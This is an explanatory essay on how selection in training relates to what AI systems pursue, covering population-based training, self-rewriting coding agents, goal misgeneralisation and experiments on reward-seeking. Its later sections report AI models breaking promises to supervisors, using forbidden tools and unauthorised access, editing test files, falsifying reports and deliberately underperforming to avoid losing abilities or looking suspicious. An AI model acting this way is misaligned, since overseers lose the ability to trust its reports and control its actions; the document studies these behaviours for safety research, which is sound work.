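| | Random search | PBT | Multiple frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 50 million steps | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 |
| After 1 billion steps | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

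Population-based training (PBT) was ahead of random search at first but hardly improved over the next 950 million steps. After a billion steps, it trailed random search on four of the five tasks, while the new method beat both on all five. On a task with a simulated human body, the researchers describe local peaks, such as running on one leg, that a population can leave only by first doing much worse.

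Besides the learning rate, repeated copying held PBT back by making the population too uniform. When Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all the settings, so that only weights could spread, PBT still did worse on some tasks than robots that never copied one another. The researchers left FIRE PBT out of their comparison because it had no public code and took a lot of computation to run, so we don't know which remedy is better.

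The programmer in these experiments wants a network that is good at the end of training, but ordinary PBT selects networks that are good now. Its population can get stuck, like the lineage on the lower of two peaks. It is hard to describe a population as pursuing high final performance when it ends up behind one with no selection at all. In both remedies, researchers changed the selection criterion to take later performance into account. FIRE PBT scores a network by the progress of its copies, and the method with several frequencies lets some networks train 50 times as long before selection.

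### Two objectives in capture the flag

The difference between a member's objective and the selection criterion is especially clear in a system that plays capture the flag in a modified version of the video game *Quake III Arena*. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 agents in two-against-two games. The agents' only inputs were the screen and the points they got.

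A single win or loss after five minutes says little about which of thousands of moves were good, and agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own table of internal rewards for 13 events, such as capturing the flag or being tagged. Each agent learns to maximise

J_inner = E[ Σ γ^t w(ρ_t) ],

where ρ_t is the event at step t, w is the agent's table of rewards, and E is the average over games. The factor γ is 0.99, so the agent gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The agent cannot change the table itself.

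Selection changes the tables by PBT. The computer estimates from past games whether a team of two copies of one agent would beat a team of two copies of another. The loser takes over the winner's network, rewards and settings. Each inherited reward or setting then has a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by a fifth. This favours tables and settings with a high value of

J_outer = P(the agent's team wins),

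where P is the probability of winning after the agent has trained with that table and those settings.

The first objective describes a member during its own training, and the second describes the replacement process, which compares members by a result that is not part of J_inner. A member can therefore do well on one objective and badly on the other. In an invented example, one agent gives itself 5 points for a capture and 1 for tagging an opponent, and another gives itself 1 for a capture and 3 for tagging. In a typical game, the first makes three captures and five tags and collects 20 points, while the second makes one capture and 20 tags and collects 61. The second agent collects about three times as many points but loses more games, so the computer replaces its table of rewards.

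Selection for winning cannot raise the population's average rate of winning, which is a reason to doubt that the population's goal is to win. Every game has one winning and one losing team, with draws broken at random in the formula, and all the players come from the same population. The average probability of winning therefore stays at a half throughout training, however good the agents become. Their skill compared with outsiders does rise, but the replacement rule never measures it.

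That skill rose so much that, in a tournament on new maps, teams of two trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than teams of two human players. Agents with hand-chosen rewards levelled off below the standard of strong human players. After twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers won only 25 per cent of their games against the agents on changing maps, although on one fixed map they learned to beat the agents consistently by studying their preferred routes.

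Jaderberg and colleagues could also tell from an agent's internal activity whether it had the flag and whether it would soon be in the opponents' base. They found a single artificial neuron that was active only when a teammate held the flag. Each agent also continually predicts its future internal reward. This is better evidence of representation than we have for any population, but it is not yet evidence that an agent represents winning as a goal. The prediction is of J_inner, and it is used in training to measure whether a move turned out better than expected, while another part of the network chooses the moves. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a trained member comes to pursue the criterion that selected it.

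### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

More recent systems apply selection to coding agents, which are programs that write code. Each agent consists of a language model and surrounding code that gives the model tools, instructions and a workflow. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had such agents rewrite their own code while the language model stayed the same. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests the result.

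The search starts with an archive of one agent. In each round, the computer chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the records of its failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The computer tests this child on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with low scores stay in the archive and can still become parents.

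After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On a second collection, Polyglot, the figure rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. They also worked with a different language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the model used during the search, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one 59.5 per cent. All these language models are now old, so the comparisons within the experiment matter more than the scores.

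The best agent's line of descent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent, in rounds 4 and 56. The lineage stuck on the lower of two peaks could rarely cross such a valley, because carriers of a single mutation died out before the second one arrived. Here the archive keeps low-scoring agents, so they can still be improved later. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder and the search did worse. They designed the archive to prevent this, and neither the low-scoring agents nor the computer had to foresee what the agents' descendants would achieve.

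These members are more goal-directed than those in most evolutionary search. A coding agent looks at its failures and writes a change intended to fix them, whereas a bacterium doesn't choose its mutations. But the agent's aim is to carry out its current instruction. It can't change the rule for choosing which agents become parents, because the researchers fixed that rule and kept it outside the code that agents could edit. They warn that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the omission worse with each generation, though they found no harmful behaviour in their own agents.

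### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming problems is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this and found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its line will do. They measure an agent's promise by its clade, the biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. Its clade metaproductivity is

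CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ],

where the maximum is over agent a and every descendant a′ that it will have by the end of the search, U is an agent's true success rate on the tests, and E is the average over the ways the search could go. This is the simpler form of the definition, which assumes that the search can identify the best agent at the end.

Nobody can calculate this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it as the share of tests that the clade has passed so far. Suppose each agent takes 20 tests. Agent A passes 12, and its two children pass 10 and 8. Agent B passes 8, and its two children pass 13 and 15. A's own score is higher, at 60 per cent to B's 40, but A's clade has passed 30 of its 60 tests (50 per cent) and B's has passed 36 (60 per cent). The Darwin Gödel Machine would therefore favour A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

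The choice of parent also allows for uncertainty. For each agent, the computer draws a random success rate from the range that fits its clade's record, and the agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so one of its agents sometimes gets the highest draw, and the clade is then tested further.

Wang and colleagues compared their estimate, which is based on an agent's descendants, with the guides used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another self-improving agent, which are based on the agent's own score. They calculated how well each one correlated with the later success of the agent's line, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Correlations for the two guides ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the method and the set of problems. The estimate based on descendants reached 0.78 on SWE-bench problems and 0.63 on Polyglot.

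Differences in the amount of evidence may explain part of this gap. If an agent has a true success rate of 50 per cent, its score on 60 problems will typically be off by about six percentage points through luck alone. A whole clade's score is less affected by luck because it draws on many more tests. The low correlations therefore show that choosing parents by their current scores is risky in practice, but they don't prove that skill at programming and skill at self-improvement are very different.

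The effect on the final result was smaller. The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench problems, compared with 32 and 30 for the two earlier methods, a difference that could easily be luck. The saving in computing time is more impressive, since the new method needed less than half as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a computer with access to every agent's true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that each modification uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none. But the actual system can only estimate clade metaproductivity from descendants that already exist. For an agent with no children yet, the estimate is based only on the agent's own score.

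This system selects parents by a property of a lineage, as Barnett and colleagues did when they let bacterial lineages go extinct for failing to switch. A feature that makes an agent's code easier to improve could spread even if it didn't raise the agent's own score, and it would then have a selected purpose at the level of the lineage. That doesn't give the lineage the goal of producing a good programmer. At the end of the search, the computer returns one agent, chosen for its own test record, and the rest of the lineage has served the researchers' purpose.

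*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that a later system by Lai and colleagues also chooses agents by the combined results of their descendants, and that another, by Liu and colleagues, solved 78.3 per cent of the set of 60 problems. The Liu system used a newer language model, so we can't tell from its score how much better its search was. A third system keeps a self-rewrite only if it passes a hidden test, so changes that merely suit the known problems are less likely to survive.

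In two other systems, the lineage or the criterion is less clear. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, in which agents from different branches contribute to the same modification. A child can then have several parents, so its success would count towards several clades. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a reviewing agent gives early judgements on the coding agents' work and evolves along with them, so part of the evidence for choosing between coders changes during the search.

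*Hyperagents* (2026) moves more of the process into the members. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed mechanism that the researchers wrote for programming problems turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next change. In the new system, agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes and applies changes. An agent could then represent the goal of making its successors better at self-improvement. To find out whether it did, a researcher would have to examine that agent as well as its lineage's rising scores.

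## Evidence on whether members pursue what they were selected for

People often infer that the products of a selection process will want whatever the process selects for. They expect a model rewarded in training for helping users to want to help users, and they expect animals to want many offspring because natural selection favours those that leave many. This inference treats a selection criterion as a goal represented in the members.

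Contraception is the standard counterexample to the claim that members pursue what they were selected for. Selection favored human brains that helped people leave descendants, yet many people choose not to have any. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the decision not to have children as a possible case of humans doing badly by evolution's criterion. Our ancestors wanted food, sex and company. Before reliable contraception, wanting sex was usually enough to produce children, so nobody had to want descendants for their own sake. Many people now use contraception to satisfy the desire for sex without having children.

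One such case shows that the inference isn't valid in general, but not how often or how badly it fails. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims. The modest one is that people regularly give up offspring for other things, and the more controversial one is that the future would not be very good if AI systems valued goodness only in the way that we value offspring. Contraception supports the modest claim, though many people also want children very much. In the discussion of *The evolution argument sucks*, one contributor points out that humans reproduce far better than chance and far worse than they could, so whether they count as pursuing evolution's criterion is a matter of interpretation.

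### An objective that nobody wrote down

Hubinger and colleagues base a general argument about trained systems on the difference between what a system is optimised for and what it optimises. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Many neural networks are like the cap, but training could also produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks the one that scores best by a standard stored inside it. They call this standard the mesa-objective, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The programmers choose the training objective but not the mesa-objective, and training ensures only that a network with that mesa-objective did well on the training tasks.

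Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it might go to a door or to a red object, and it could be equally skilful either way.

To confirm the whole argument, a researcher would have to find the search and the stored standard inside a network. Showing that the network heads for the wrong thing isn't enough, because a set of simple reactions could produce the same behavior. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick appears to pursue an objective if "behave like a brick" counts as one.

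In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against a more specific version of the inference, the common assumption that a very capable network trained by reinforcement learning would try to get as much reward as possible. In this kind of training, the network acts, receives a number called the reward, and has its weights adjusted to make whatever led to a high reward more likely. Turner argued that reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it, which are usually about the task. On this account, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin has mostly been thinking about rubbish and bins, so it becomes more inclined to put rubbish in bins. He reserved the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward to finishing the task when it can have only one.

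Turner later restricted the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer Gwern disagreed and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms. The argument is also weaker for language models than for game-playing networks. A network trained from scratch has no concept of reward at first, so it can't think about reward early in training. A language model has already read much about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about them can occur early and be reinforced like any others.

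### A coin that was always on the right

The first experiments used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, where the player avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward only by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end as competently as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to a new setting but the goal its designers intended does not.

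A success rate can make an agent seem to pursue a goal that it doesn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time. But a baseline agent got it 55.50 per cent of the time, because the coin is often in the way of a player running right. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

By the test that Sober's ball-sorting toy suggests, the reward in this game was for the coin, because it would have moved with the coin if someone had moved the coin during training. But nobody did, so an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to go right made the same moves and got the same reward. Training can only respond to what a network does, so it could not favour one of these agents over the other.

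Varying the coin's position during training reduces this problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level if the training coins had been placed at random within the rightmost fifth.

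Two other games from Langosco and colleagues show different failures. In one, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, although shape and colour had predicted the reward equally well in training. In the other, agents earned rewards by opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys became twice as common as chests, the agents still tended to waste time collecting all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They had come to pursue a means to the reward, as people who want sex but not children pursue a means to reproduction.

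Different parts of the same member may learn different wrong goals. The CoinRun agent has one component that chooses its moves and another that estimates how much reward is coming. Langosco and colleagues found that the first had learned to go right, while the second had learned to value a particular location. To exclude systems that only look goal-directed, their definition requires that the behaviour fit a description of an agent better than a description of a device, following the method of Orseau and colleagues. They applied this test in a small grid world. The CoinRun results are good evidence that the agent's behaviour is directed towards an end nobody intended, but they don't show that it searches through plans, as Hubinger and colleagues had imagined.

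### Three motives with one training record

The same ambiguity affects language models, which could have many more motives than running right. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model, in which a motivation persists if it causes behaviour that gets it selected. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one network rather than copying the best of many, so here the motivations compete inside a single member.

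Suppose a coding model earns a reward whenever its program passes some tests. It might write good programs because its goal is the reward. Its goal might instead be influence over what happens after training, which good programs help it gain because developers deploy models that score well. Or it might have neither goal, only habits such as reading the error message, fixing that line and running the tests again.

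A toy calculation shows why we can't tell from the training record which is true. Suppose reward-seeking, influence-seeking and habit control 1, 1 and 98 per cent of the model's decisions. Each round of training multiplies each share by the reward it earned and rescales the shares to add up to 100, as selection did with the fast and slow copiers. If all three motives lead to programs that pass, the shares are still 1, 1 and 98 after a million rounds, so the outcome depends entirely on the motives the model started with.

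Suppose that some of the tests have flaws, and that the two motives that involve thinking about scores lead the model to exploit them and score 5 per cent higher than habit does. The combined odds of these motives against habit start at 2 to 98 and grow by a factor of 1.05 each round, so they control most decisions from round 80. But reward-seeking and influence-seeking remain equally common. Real training is more complicated, and a habit of exploiting flawed tests would do just as well as either motive. Still, the example shows how imperfect scoring could make a model care more about its scores without revealing why.

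An experimenter can separate the motives by changing the setting so that things that went together in training now call for different actions.

| What the model believes | If it seeks reward | If it seeks influence | If it has only habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests earns reward and leads to deployment | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The grader rewards one style of code and the developers want another | Uses the grader's style | Uses the grader's style, if the grader decides its future | Keeps its usual style |
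| A high score earns reward, but developers will then remove some of its abilities | Scores high | Scores low | Scores high |

Telling the three motives apart takes more than one change. A conflict between the grader and the developers can separate habits from the other two motives, and a penalty for high scores can separate influence-seeking from the rest.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

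Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran an experiment of the kind in the table's second row. They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its work. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and style guides. They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

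Their early attempts changed only what the model believed about one party. If the documents described the grader as preferring a certain style, the model could infer that users would like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So the researchers set two parties against each other. One copy of a model learned, for example, that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language and that users prefer explicit loops. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is then

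rate of compact lists when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them,

so a model that always follows the grader scores 100 percentage points and one that always follows the users scores −100. For averages over several features, the researchers use the logarithm of the odds instead of the rate.

To check the method, they trained three models, each to please a known party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison. Only the model trained to please users differed, leaning slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because its training had not worked well.

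Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, the leadership or an invented European law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to all the documents.

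In one test of honesty, the model needs a tool to finish its task, but to get the necessary access it has to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. It did so only 9 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leaders want the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The odds of a broken promise were therefore nearly 70 times as high in the first condition as in the second for the late version, and about twice as high for the early one. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the first condition, so most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second task, in which the model could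 falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, or get reward in ways the designers didn't intend. These models had learned to edit the files containing the tests. On the choice between compact lists and loops, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one method.

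This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader can guide a model's behaviour. However, the finding that reward-seeking grew during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The recipe needed many adjustments before it worked reliably, so a low score on a new model could just mean that the documents had failed to change its beliefs. Breaking a promise also doesn't make the late version a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because doing so got the task done as well.

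*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* comes closer to Turner's test. It describes a prompt that gives o3 a request for an odd or an even number and a hint that the opposite kind earns the reward. The late version followed the hint more often than either the early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt included a statement that this was misaligned or a warning that people would review its reasoning. In some runs, it concluded that the warning was a bluff.

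Some readers concluded from these results that the late version cared only about its reward in the current task. The post's author thinks "we can't tell what it is". One commenter objected that a model with hidden long-term aims would not risk exposure for so small a gain. The author replied that misbehaviour on this scale rarely delays a model's release, so a model that wanted influence would lose little by it. On this point, the test makes reward-seeking and influence-seeking no easier to tell apart than they were in the toy calculation.

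More direct evidence comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues report, from an Anthropic document about its Claude Fable 5 model, that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A represented goal has to pass this test, in which changing the representation changes the behaviour. The result shows that a representation of the grader helps to guide the model, but not whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake.

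### Scoring low on purpose

Evidence for influence-seeking has to come from cases like the table's last row, in which a high score harms the model's prospects. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya that OpenAI published in March 2026, includes such a test. The model answers a set of questions after learning that scoring above a certain threshold will have an unwelcome consequence, such as developers removing some of its abilities and not deploying it. At the end of the capabilities run, o3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7 per cent of samples. The released model, which had also been through safety training, did so in 10.8 per cent. According to the study, concern about deployment or lost abilities seems to explain this at least partly, and the behaviour persisted through many changes to the test.

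A model whose only motive was a high score, or which had only the habit of answering correctly, would not do this. But o3 knew that it was in an evaluation, and it may have guessed that the evaluators wanted a low score. The share of samples in which it reasoned about such matters rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent over the same period. The result also concerns only a small minority of answers by a now-old model. It is reasonable evidence that models sometimes act to influence what developers do to them, but it does little to show that o3 had a lasting aim of doing so.

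Højmark and colleagues report a more recent case, in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Here too, the model gave up some of its score because of how people might respond.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" for any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the story in the prompt. During o3's capabilities training run, the share of alignment-test samples in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it had not trained on any such tests. OpenAI has also seen more metagaming in newer training runs.

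Safety training may not remove metagaming. On a task about falsifying logs, observed metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of the capabilities run and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight, and OpenAI does not yet know which. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. The transcripts are hard to interpret, which is a good reason to prefer experiments that change a model's beliefs and measure what it does.

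### How much humans can tell us about networks

Researchers disagree about whether the human example gave reason to expect these results. Hubinger and colleagues called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but said they did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Some writers draw a more ambitious prediction from it. Evolution, they argue, produced brains whose abilities then grew far faster than evolution could have improved them, and they expect AI systems' abilities to outpace training in the same way. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution does not support this prediction.

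One reason to doubt the analogy is that evolution had much less control over people than training has over a network. Selection could affect a person's desires only through genes, which set up some drives and a brain that then learned from decades of experience. Selection could not correct what the brain learned before the next generation. Training adjusts the network's own weights repeatedly, and developers can add new examples when they notice a problem, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving a few coins. Our ancestors also had no concept of a gene, so evolution could hardly have made them want to spread their genes, whereas language models do have concepts of honesty and helpfulness.

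A defender of the analogy can reply that many people now understand genetics and still don't try to leave as many descendants as possible, so having the concept of what you were selected for isn't enough to make you pursue it. And a model that has concepts of honesty and helpfulness also has the concept of a grader. People who use contraception ignore the criterion they were selected by, whereas the late version of o3 often followed what it believed its criterion to be, even when its developers wanted something else. "It was selected for reward, so it wants reward" may be roughly true of some models, but experiments have to establish it for each one.

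The size of a population is no evidence about what its members want. *Are humans misaligned with evolution* includes the view that humanity is an excellent example of success rather than misalignment, because *Homo sapiens* has become so numerous. But eight billion people could exist because everyone wants descendants, or because nearly everyone wants sex and is fond of the babies that result. Population size isn't a good measure of what selection favours within a species either, since defectors in the prisoner's dilemma spread while the average number of offspring falls.

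*The evolution argument sucks* makes a better point on the same side. Evolution could have given people a higher sex drive or a stronger obsession with babies, and the fact that it didn't suggests that these would have had drawbacks. If so, our moderate interest in having children may have been close to the best that selection could do in the past. Our use of contraception would then be a failure to adapt to a new situation, like the CoinRun agent's failure when the coin moved. People would still be pursuing something other than what they were selected for. But CoinRun shows the same thing in a neural network, so we no longer need the human case to show that it can happen.

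### Two errors

It is a mistake to assume that members pursue the criterion they were selected by. Someone who assumed this about CoinRun would say that the agent wants coins because touching them earned it reward, and would see no reason to move the coin and check. The same mistake is easy to make about a language model that behaves honestly while its graders reward honesty. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when its graders rewarded honesty, but the researchers could infer little from this about what it would do with a different grader.

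The converse error is to attribute the members' goals to the process that selected them. In the capture-the-flag experiment, an agent's internal rewards could lead it to value tagging opponents above everything else, but the replacement rule would still favour whichever agents won. Parents may love their children and plan for their future, but that doesn't show that natural selection loves or plans. Similarly, a model may underperform to protect its abilities even if its training process didn't have the goal of preserving them.

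This second error could also send developers looking for the wrong fault. The late version of o3 readily broke its promises, but OpenAI reports that observed successful reward hacking remained very rare in all the environments used in that part of the run. A developer who assumed that training had regularly rewarded cheating might search those environments for the grader that taught the model to cheat and not find one.

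## Models and observations of AI families and groups of AI agents

An AI family is a lineage of models linked by what developers copy from one to the next. The most obvious example is weights. When developers fine-tune a model, they train its weights further on new examples, so the new model starts with nearly all of its parent's abilities. A model can also inherit through training data, for example when developers train it on an older model's answers. It can inherit code, such as the training program, and design choices, such as the size of the network. A new model may take its design from one ancestor and its data from another, but have newly trained weights.

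Selection acts on a family when people copy some of its models more than others. A laboratory may build on whichever version did best on its tests and drop the rest. Customers influence which models are copied by paying for one and not another, and hobbyists by choosing which free model to adapt. A family can therefore have several selection criteria, and its original developer may control only some of them.

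### What a user talks to

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find a cheap train ticket to Vienna. The goal of finding one could belong to the running copy of the model, since only that copy is searching for fares. The weights affect how every copy behaves, but they are a file that does nothing until a computer runs it. The model family includes years of earlier and later versions, and the developer is a company that wants to sell subscriptions.

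Even a single running copy of a model is hard to identify. A data centre may process a user's first message on one machine and the second on another, while both machines also serve other people. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares several views of what the individual is. One view is that it is the model in the abstract, which would mean that one individual behaves very differently in different conversations. Another is that it is a particular machine running the model, in which case several individuals may contribute to a single conversation. A third view is that it is the model as it runs on one conversation, whatever the hardware. Philosophers call this a virtual instance.

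The third view runs into difficulty because a service may switch models partway through a conversation, for example by passing a hard question to a model that reasons for longer. On this view, the user would then have talked to two individuals. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), prefers to identify the individual with the thread, a series of virtual instances that each take over the conversation from the last. He calls the thread a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which is close to saying that it has as-if agency. *Where is the Mind?* defends identifying the individual with the virtual instance even when the model changes.

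Both views can be true of goals. If a second model takes over a conversation and keeps looking for a ticket to Vienna, that goal was carried over in the text of the conversation. If the first model kept flattering the user and the second doesn't, the flattery came from the first model's weights. An experimenter could therefore swap models mid-conversation to find out which of an assistant's aims belong to the thread and which to the model. Neither kind of aim would belong to the model family, because the family as a whole takes no part in the conversation.

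### Family trees on a public repository

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people publish models for others to download and adapt. One family, descended from IBM's language model granite-3.1, has 147 members in five generations. Granite-3.1 has eighteen children. Five are fine-tuned, and the rest are quantised, meaning that they store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the eighteen have children of their own, and one has many more than the other.

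The researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. Models from the same family had more similar metadata than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent, which random mutation wouldn't produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and ten of them change at random in each child. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but the two children share only about 81 with each other. If the same ten traits change in the same way in both children, they share all 100. The similarity between siblings arises because people who adapt models seem to make many of the same changes.

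These changes have a direction. Licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes in violation of the parent's licence. Multilingual models give rise to English-only ones, and documentation gets shorter. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the market or developers' habits push models this way.

The drift of many lineages in the same direction is some evidence of directed behaviour, but selection may contribute little to that drift. The researchers compared parents with their children, so the trends they found belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. To find selection for permissive licences, they would have to show that models with such licences have more children than other models. Popularity isn't a reliable substitute for counting children. The model with the most children in their data was FLUX.1-dev, which generates images, while the most downloaded model was one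 that detects explicit images. The records also describe how people document models, so they provide little evidence about how the models behave and no evidence about whether any of them represents a goal.

### Hendrycks's case for expecting selfish AI

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects AI to evolve in a more dangerous direction. He argues that competition between companies and between armies may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

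To support the first premise, he argues that AI systems vary, that developers keep and copy some of their features, and that some systems spread more than others. If AI systems designed and launched their own successors, millions of generations might pass in a human lifetime.

His story about side-constraints illustrates the second premise. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. Competition could similarly favour agents that mislead people, gain influence over them, and make themselves hard to switch off. A careful developer who refuses to build such agents may lose customers to a careless one, so making some AI systems safe would not be enough.

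The word "selfish" has two meanings in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits by their effects: they expand AIs' influence at people's expense. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors is selfish if those successors are harder to understand, even if it only did what its users asked. But Hendrycks also says that selfish agents will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a claim about what they want. Competition could produce AIs that gain influence at people's expense without wanting to, just as a payroll program that every company depends on has a great deal of influence without wanting to keep it.

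### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dogs meet them too, and selection has made many breeds meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding. Hendrycks's conclusion requires selection to be blind, with nobody looking ahead and deciding which members reproduce, but a population can meet the minimal conditions without blind selection.

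Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, because most of them choose their own mates. Language models qualified when Boudry and Friederich were writing, because people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing with other models in the wild.

Competition between companies need not make their products more dangerous either. Airlines compete, and flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers care about safety. Boudry and Friederich note that Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

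A domesticated line serves the goals of whoever controls its breeding, as far as they can recognise what they want. A spaniel's floppy ears have a selected purpose, because they spread by pleasing people, but the wish for a cute dog belonged to the breeders. Boudry and Friederich think it isn't strictly wrong to say that the spaniel's genes manipulated people into copying them, but that this adds nothing once we know what breeders like. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". If an army selected AI weapons for being lethal, those weapons would be domesticated and would serve the army's goal.

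An invented example shows how much depends on what people can detect. Suppose that companies copy rule-breaking agents 5 per cent more often than law-abiding ones, because they bring in more business, but that inspectors catch and withdraw a fraction c of them in each round. The odds of rule-breaking against law-abiding agents then change in each round by a factor of

1.05 × (1 − c).

Rule-breaking dies out if inspectors catch more than about 4.8 per cent of rule-breakers each round. If they catch 10 per cent, the ratio of rule-breakers to rule-followers halves about every 12 rounds. At 2 per cent, it doubles about every 24. Imperfect inspection can therefore keep a line domesticated, but only if inspectors can tell which agents break the rules.

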